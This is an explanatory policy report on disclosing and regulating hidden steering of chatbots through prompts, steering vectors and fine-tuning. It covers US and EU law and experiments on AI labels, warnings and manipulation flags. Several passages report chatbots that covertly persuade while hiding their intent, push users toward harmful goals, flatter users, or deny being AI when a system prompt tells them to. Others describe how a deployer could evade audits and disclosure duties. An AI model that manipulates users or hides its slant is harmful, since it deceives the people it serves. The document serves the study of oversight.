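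- It must have published procedures to prevent content about suicide and self-harm and to refer users to crisis services, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains.
- If it knows that a user is a minor, it must always say that the chatbot is an AI and suggest a break after every three hours of continuous use, according to the law firm ZwillGen.
- From July 2027, it must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

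People injured by a violation can sue the company. A similar New York law, in effect since November 2025, requires reminders for adults as well as minors.

The California law does not limit how warm or flattering a chatbot can be. An early version of the bill required companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging people to use a chatbot more, but legislators removed that requirement. The reminders that remain in the law would have had no effect in Kirk and colleagues' trial, because they apply only after three hours and the trial's daily conversations were much shorter.

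### Neutrality rules for models the government buys

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The second principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asked for them or can readily find out about them.

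Under the order, a company can make such a disclosure by providing its system prompt, specifications, test results or other documents. Agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable.

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the White House budget office (OMB) told agencies how to carry out the order. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* reports that agencies had until March 11, 2026 to change their buying policies. According to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*, companies that want federal contracts must measure political bias in their models and disclose the results.

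Hickok (2026) criticises OMB for letting companies evaluate themselves and for looking only lightly at existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a serious weakness because a company can choose the questions, scoring and settings. It could, for instance, report excellent results for a model tested with no system prompt. Bućan and colleagues' experiment suggests that such results would reveal very little about the product agencies actually use.

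The rules also cover only what the government buys. A company could sell agencies a neutral version of its model and offer the public a slanted one. The *New York Times* found a similar difference between the public Grok and the version xAI sells to businesses.

### Limits from the First Amendment

The government has wide freedom to choose what it buys, but the First Amendment restricts its power over speech between a company and the public. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social networks arrange posts, the Supreme Court held that a state may not alter private speech to achieve its preferred ideological balance. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court gave video games full First Amendment protection. *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Fentonmiller, 2026) cites both cases against the FTC's proposal and notes that the agency identified no deceived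 consumer.

The EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argues that the proposal would make the FTC the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough, and that requiring disclaimers would make this worse. It also warns that vague rules let officials informally pressure companies. The ACLU (2026) takes the more qualified view that some uses of AI are protected speech or editorial activity and others are not.

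Courts have not settled how far this protection extends to chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, declined at an early stage to treat Character.AI's output as speech. A company that deliberately gives its chatbot a political view has a better claim to protection than one whose chatbot produces harmful replies that nobody chose. A deployer could therefore defend a slant in court as its own editorial choice, even if it had never told users about it.

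A law that banned chatbots from favouring one party would almost certainly fail in court. The government can ban false claims about a product, because the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial speech. Disclosure requirements fall in between. The Supreme Court allows the government to require factual, uncontroversial statements that prevent customers from being deceived, but is stricter about other compelled speech. A required notice that a chatbot's instructions favour certain sources might pass as factual, but a notice that the chatbot is biased would be much easier to challenge.

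### Three chatbots under these rules

Suppose one company steers its chatbot to be warmer, another steers its chatbot towards a political party, and a third fine-tunes its chatbot to favour the company's own products. All three chatbots are open to the public, and none of the companies tells users what it has done.

| | Warmer | Towards a party | Towards its own products |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is banned | In the EU, warmth that distorts decisions and is likely to cause significant harm | A false promise of neutrality; sale to US federal agencies if the slant stays hidden | Misleading people about something that affects a purchase |
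| What the company must disclose | That it is an AI; in California, also the warnings and reminders for companion chatbots | In the EU, that it is an AI, and the sponsor if someone paid | The commercial motive, if it is not clear from the context |
| What the rules leave alone | The steering strength, changes to it, and attachment without serious harm | In most cases, an unpaid slant made of true facts | Open promotion, such as a shop's assistant recommending the shop's goods |

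The warm chatbot might also fall under the FTC's theory because Kirk and colleagues' vector increased sycophancy along with warmth, and a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear does not put accuracy first. The FTC would have to show that the company deliberately chose to put something else ahead of accuracy. A company that knew only about the warmth could call the sycophancy a side effect, so companies have some reason not to look for such effects.

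The partisan chatbot is the least regulated of the three, even though it raises the most obvious concern for democracy. European law requires significant harm before it prohibits such a chatbot, and American law mostly protects political views. But EU data protection law treats political opinions as sensitive, so a company that inferred users' opinions from their conversations and used them to choose whose answers to slant would usually need explicit consent.

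The chatbot that favours its own company's products faces the clearest rules, because lawmakers dealt with disguised advertising long before chatbots existed. EU consumer law requires a business to reveal its commercial intent unless the context makes it obvious. The FTC has applied similar reasoning to advertisements that look like news articles. Customers expect a shop's assistant to promote the shop's goods, but they would not expect promotion from a general assistant when they ask for impartial advice.

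Chang and colleagues' results suggest that that company's sales training might also lead its chatbot to argue for conspiracy theories. If this happened and caused significant harm, the company could not escape the EU's ban just by showing that it never intended this.

### Whether any rule names the method

None of these rules mentions steering vectors or persona settings. The AI Act's ban on manipulation, section 5 and California's law apply equally to prompts, vectors and changes to the weights, so a company cannot escape them by switching methods. But regulators usually have to start from visible effects, which can be hard to find.

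The federal neutrality order is more technically detailed than the others. It lists the system prompt as something a company can disclose and advises agencies against demanding the weights. If a company slanted its model through steering or fine-tuning, the system prompt would not reveal the slant. An agency would have to rely on test results, which the company could produce itself.

The EU does have one threshold that depends directly on changes to a model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Training a model takes roughly

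C = 6ND

operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For Qwen2.5-7B, the model Chang and colleagues fine-tuned, N is about 7.6 billion and D about 18 trillion, so C is about 8 × 10²³ and a third of it is about 2.7 × 10²³. Their longest runs took four hours on one graphics processor. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the top speed of a common data-centre chip, that is 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or nearly 20,000 times below the threshold. Computing a steering vector takes even less. A company could therefore change a model's persuasive behaviour considerably without coming anywhere near the point at which the EU would treat it as the provider of a new model.

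## What a duty to disclose steering could require

Existing law rarely requires a company to tell anyone that it has steered its chatbot. Lawmakers could require companies to inform users, the public, auditors or regulators, but each group needs different information. A user can act on one sentence about what the chatbot has been steered to do, but not on a steering vector made up of thousands of numbers. An auditor can test the vector, and needs it to check whether the sentence is accurate.

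### What each group could learn

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) propose borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which make advertisers name the sponsor. A deployer whose chatbot argues for a position would have to tell users that the chatbot is an AI and show them its aim and the instructions behind it. Users would then know which position the chatbot was meant to promote, provided the deployer told the truth. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

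The deployer's software should display this notice, because models do not reliably disclose such things themselves. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) reports that the system prompt could stop chatbots from admitting they were AI when asked. Even after the researchers added the sentence "Always disclose you are AI when asked", the models disclosed it less than a quarter of the time under adversarial prompts, and in many cases never.

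Some companies already publish part of what the public would need. xAI publishes Grok's prompts, which lets reporters replay old versions of the chatbot, and Anthropic posts dated system prompts for its Claude apps. OpenAI publishes current and earlier versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Under the February 2025 version, models should not steer users towards an agenda, and selective emphasis counts as a form of steering. Outsiders can test a chatbot against a specification like this.

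A change log could also cover steering vectors and fine-tuning, which neither a prompt nor a specification would reveal. A useful entry might read, "Since October 20, answers about housing in Britain have given more weight to arguments for building." It would also include the number of users affected and any change in the company's test results.

Auditors would need the weights, the steering vectors and their strengths, the rules for when steering switches on, and the training records. The training records could show what the company wanted, for instance if it had rewarded replies for warmth. The EU's Digital Services Act is a precedent. It requires the largest online platforms to have an independent audit every year and to give the auditors access to their data. Its weakness is that each platform chooses and pays its own auditor.

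A duty to disclose could require developers to send regulators regular filings and incident reports. A 2025 California law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It defines these mainly by deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a slanted chatbot would not qualify. Legislators could add a category for unauthorised changes to a chatbot's political answers, which would have covered the two changes that xAI blamed on employees.

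### Labels that say "AI"

The simplest notice tells people that a machine wrote the text. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans, who each read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies. Some saw a label saying that an expert AI model had written it, some saw a label saying that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), even though nearly 95% of the people who saw it believed it.

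Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found the same in live conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot moved people's views by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. Participants learned almost nothing new from the label, since 98% to 99% of each group, including the one without a label, knew they were talking to an AI.

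*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an earlier experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI. This seems to conflict with the two newer experiments, but those measured how the arguments affected people, which is not the same as how persuasive people judged them to be.

### Warnings about what the chatbot is trying to do

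A third group in the British trial saw the AI label together with the chatbot's actual instructions. These named the policy it would argue for and told it to use facts and evidence and to hide its goal. Persuasion fell to 6.3 points, about half the effect in the other groups. The trial tested all of this information together, so it doesn't show which part mattered.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tried to separate the effect of a general warning from that of a specific one. Across two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot that tried to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present only one side. In the second experiment, another group read the warning and also learned which side the chatbot would argue.

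Overall, the warnings cut the change in people's views by about 48%. In the second experiment, the general warning reduced it by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5, a difference that could easily be chance. The 48% is less precise than it looks because some of the change it is based on was not persuasion. The chatbot nearly always argued against a person's first answer, and extreme first answers tend to drift back towards the middle anyway. Pooled in points instead of percentages, the reduction was only about 2 points out of 100.

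If a general warning works as well as a specific one, a regulator could require the same sentence on every chatbot. But that would not put a company with a slanted chatbot at any disadvantage to an honest one. In the British trial, people who saw the instructions also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. The risk of that reaction gives companies a reason not to slant their chatbots, and only a specific disclosure can create it.

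### Where warnings have failed

The chatbot openly argued a case in both of those trials. Warnings have been less effective when the AI was helping with a task, which is closer to how a covert slant would reach people.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University. Participants wrote short essays while an AI suggested phrases that favoured one side. In the first experiment, with 1,485 people, attitudes to standardised testing shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. In the second, with 1,097 people, the researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift.

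In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested labels in an online bookshop. In two experiments, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to keep, and the researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
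|---|---|---|
| Higher placement in ordinary search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| A chatbot that listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| A chatbot that tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| A chatbot that persuaded while hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant. The standard errors are consistent with anything from a reduction of about 12 points to a slight increase, so labels may help somewhat. Participants also had little reason to avoid the sponsored books, which were no worse than the others. They might take more notice of a label on a loan or a medicine.

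The last row is the most relevant to covert steering. By chance, people would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Telling the model to hide its intent cut its effect from about 41 percentage points above chance to about 21. A deployer who wants to stay unnoticed can therefore keep roughly half the effect, and few users can detect the steering.

### Flags that appear during the conversation

Williams-Ceci wondered whether warnings need to appear alongside the biased text. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar with 488 people who asked a chatbot for everyday advice. The chatbot had a hidden prompt to push them towards a harmful goal, such as taking big risks with their money. About half the participants saw a notice after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each manipulative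 reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking the tag highlighted the manipulative phrase and named the hidden aim it might serve.

People moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without the flags and 3.3 points with them. This is the largest protective effect in these experiments. Smith and colleagues did not test the notice without the tags, so part of the effect may be due to the notice itself. They also did not include an honest chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show whether such flags would make people reject good advice.

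The flags were accurate because the chatbot had to choose a tactic before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that choice. Smith and colleagues first tried to detect tactics from the text alone. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while an AI classifier barely agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11). An independent browser extension could not yet provide reliable flags, so for now the flags would have to come from the deployer's own system.

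Even then, a steering vector involves no written plan to display. The software could report only that steering was on and how strong it was. A flag could read "this reply was adjusted to be warmer", but it could not identify which phrase resulted from the steering.

### Knowing about AI

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot without telling them which. About 54% of those with a biased chatbot noticed the bias, but it appeared to influence them as much as those who didn't. In one analysis, Democrats discussing conservative topics were less affected if they said they knew more than most about AI, and two other results gave weak evidence of the same effect.

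This is weak evidence for education as a remedy. The researchers could not assign knowledge at random, only about 120 people claimed to have it, and Aldahoul and colleagues found no such protection in a larger trial. A short warning just before a conversation is better supported than general familiarity with AI.

### Giving users the controls

Instead of telling users about steering, a chatbot could let them control it. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025) built steering into three chatbot interfaces and tested them with 14 people, who planned trips, gifts and meals. In one, users set the strength of the steering with a slider, for instance from "budget" to "luxury". Another set the strength from users' choices between pairs of answers. The last adjusted the strength according to how satisfied the user's messages sounded, and displayed the result as a percentage.

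The chatbot's suggestions matched people's stated preferences better with the slider (a correlation of 0.46) and the paired choices (0.59) than with an ordinary chatbot (0.03). The version that learned from messages did little better than the ordinary one (0.14), yet five people liked it best, compared with six for the slider and three for the paired choices. People also felt more in control of whichever version they liked best, whether or not they were. A deployer could therefore offer a control that users like but that barely changes the chatbot's suggestions.

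A slider also covers only the vector it is attached to. Suppose the user controls a strength u for a warmth vector v, while the deployer adds a hidden vector w at strength α:

h′ = h + uv + αw

If v has length 1, the total push along the warmth direction is u + α(w·v), where w·v measures how much v and w overlap. With an overlap of 0.5 and α at 1, a user who sets the slider to 0 still gets a push of 0.5. With no overlap, for example because w is a partisan direction, the slider has no effect on the push along w.

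Letting users turn steering off would do more than disclosure alone. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one way of recommending content that does not rely on profiling the user, and a similar rule could give chatbot users a version without steering. This is simple when the steering uses a vector, which the software can leave out. Fine-tuning cannot be switched off this way, so the company would have to keep an older model running.

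### Showing users what the model infers about them

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes TalkTuner, which uses probes on a version of Llama 2 to display the model's guesses about a user's age, gender, education and social class. Users can correct a guess, and the software changes the model's activations to match. In a test with 19 people, most of them students or researchers, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six messages. Over whole conversations, the guesses were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

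Nearly half of the participants found biased answers by changing the settings. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, set social class to low, and got an eight-day trip. Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) give another example in their talk *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*. The chatbot classed a user as middle class and said there were direct flights from Boston to Hawaii. When the social class setting was changed to low, it said there were none.

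A dashboard like this could help people notice that a chatbot treats them differently because of its guesses about them. Five participants were uncomfortable seeing the guesses, though one of them said that if the chatbot was making them anyway, it was better to see and adjust them. But the dashboard doesn't show what the deployer wants, and the deployer decides which guesses to display, so a company that flattered lonely users could leave out loneliness.

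*Neural Transparency* (2025) describes a tool for people who design their own chatbots. It uses persona vectors to predict from a system prompt how strongly the chatbot will show traits such as sycophancy or empathy. An independent body could give users similar scores before they start a conversation. It would have to measure the running product, since scores based on the prompt would not reflect any steering the deployer added afterwards.

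### Objections to disclosure

If a duty to disclose steering is badly drafted, companies can rightly object that it covers everything they do, because all training steers a model. Lawmakers could start by requiring companies to disclose the aims they have chosen, since only the models with a hidden instruction detectably influenced people in Aldahoul and colleagues' trial. This narrower duty would miss steering that nobody chose, as when a company trains its model on users' ratings and the model learns to flatter them.

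Disclosure could also help people get around safeguards, as Anthropic argued about Claude Fable 5. A company can avoid much of this risk by publishing the subject of a safeguard and its effect on answers, while showing only auditors what triggers it. The argument hardly applies to a political slant, because the people who would "evade" it are users looking for a balanced answer. It is stronger for steering that helps people. If a company steered its chatbot to talk users out of conspiracy theories, a warning might weaken that too. Orchinik and Rand did not test this, and their finding that warnings left general trust in AI almost unchanged doesn't show whether it would happen.

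Trade secrets are a weaker reason not to disclose steering. Users need to know the aim and direction of a slant, but they don't need the numbers in the vector, and competitors can compute a simple vector themselves in minutes. Training data and methods are worth more to competitors, but auditors can examine them under a duty of confidentiality.

Some evidence supports the objection that nobody reads notices. In a pilot for Smith and colleagues' study, 12 people tried an interface with a detailed side panel and mostly ignored the panel. One of Bo and colleagues' participants reported mostly ignoring the percentages on the screen. In the British trial, 97.8% of people remembered the AI label, but they were paid participants seeing it for the first time. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect the effect of their fuller notice to fade with repetition.

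This is a good reason to keep notices in the conversation short and rare. It matters less for a public log, which works even if hardly anyone reads it. If one in 100,000 of a chatbot's 100 million users looked at its log, the log would have 1,000 readers. A single reader of Anthropic's system card started the argument over Fable 5.

### Where to set the threshold

A duty based on intent matches most people's sense of what is wrong with a hidden slant. But intent is hard to prove, and companies could respond by keeping fewer records. Such a duty would also miss unintended effects, such as the sycophancy that came with Kirk and colleagues' warmth vector.

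A list of topics, such as candidates, parties and ballot measures, would be clearer but would miss slants on unexpected topics. When Tam steered a model along a partisan direction, its advice on where to live changed.

Measuring the effect on people comes closest to the harm, but it is expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ points between two groups, a trial needs about

n = 15.7 × σ² / δ²

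people in each, where σ is the standard deviation of the change in their ratings. In Smith and colleagues' control group, σ was 25. Detecting a 5-point effect would then take about 390 people per group, and a 2-point effect about 2,450. A company would have to repeat this for every topic and every major update.

Measuring the answers is much easier, because a company can generate thousands of them overnight. A regulator could require disclosure whenever the share of answers favouring one side of a listed topic differs by more than, say, 5 percentage points from the share a reference model produces with the published specification and prompt. For warmth, it could use a score like the one Kirk and colleagues used for relationship-seeking. The 5-point threshold would be a political choice, since no experiment shows how much variation is harmless.

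The reference model has to stay fixed. If a company could compare each version only with the one before, it could move the answers by 4 points a month, or 40 points in ten months, without crossing the threshold. A fixed reference goes out of date as events change the right answers, so the test would need some questions about settled matters. The specification must also contain definite commitments. If a company wrote only that its chatbot "may reflect a range of perspectives", it could hardly ever depart from its specification.

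### Technique or effect

Suppose a deployer uses a steering vector to raise the share of answers that favour one party from 50% to 70%, and then switches to fine-tuning. The table compares a duty to disclose any use of steering vectors with a duty to disclose any measured slant of more than 5 points.

| What the deployer does | Duty tied to the technique | Duty tied to the effect on answers |
|---|---|---|
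| Steers answers from 50% to 70% | Applies | Applies |
| Fine-tunes the model to give the same answers | No longer applies | Still applies |
| Steers only one user in ten | Applies | Easily missed, because the overall share rises by just 2 points |
| Steers to reduce invented facts, with no slant | Applies, though few users need the warning | Does not apply |
| Causes a 20-point slant by accident in a routine update | Does not apply | Applies |

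The first duty is easy to escape. The deployer could even write the same vector into the model's bias terms, then argue that the company is no longer steering the model. Legislators could extend the duty to fine-tuning, the selection of draft replies and the choice of search sources, but it would then cover nearly every update, and users would get so many notices that none would stand out.

One advantage of a duty to disclose steering is that nobody has to agree on what a balanced answer looks like. The company's records can show whether the software adds a vector. The duty also applies as soon as the company turns the steering on, even if no tester has yet thought of a question that would reveal it.

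The two can work together if the effect determines when a company must tell people, and the technique determines what it must keep for auditors. In September, the deployer in the example would have to publish the slant and store the vector, its strength and a record of who received it. After the switch to fine-tuning in October, the answers would still favour the party 70% of the time, so the deployer would have to keep the public notice up. It would now have to store the training data and both sets of weights. If the deployer took the notice down, an auditor could find the 20-point gap with about 90 answers from the live chatbot and 90 from the reference model.

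The combined duty works less well against a deployer who targets particular users. If the deployer uses a steering vector, the records show who was steered. But a deployer can instead fine-tune a model to slant its answers whenever a conversation suggests that the user is, for example, elderly or undecided, which leaves no setting for each user to record. An auditor would have to look for such a pattern in the training data, or ask the chatbot the same questions while posing as many different kinds of user.
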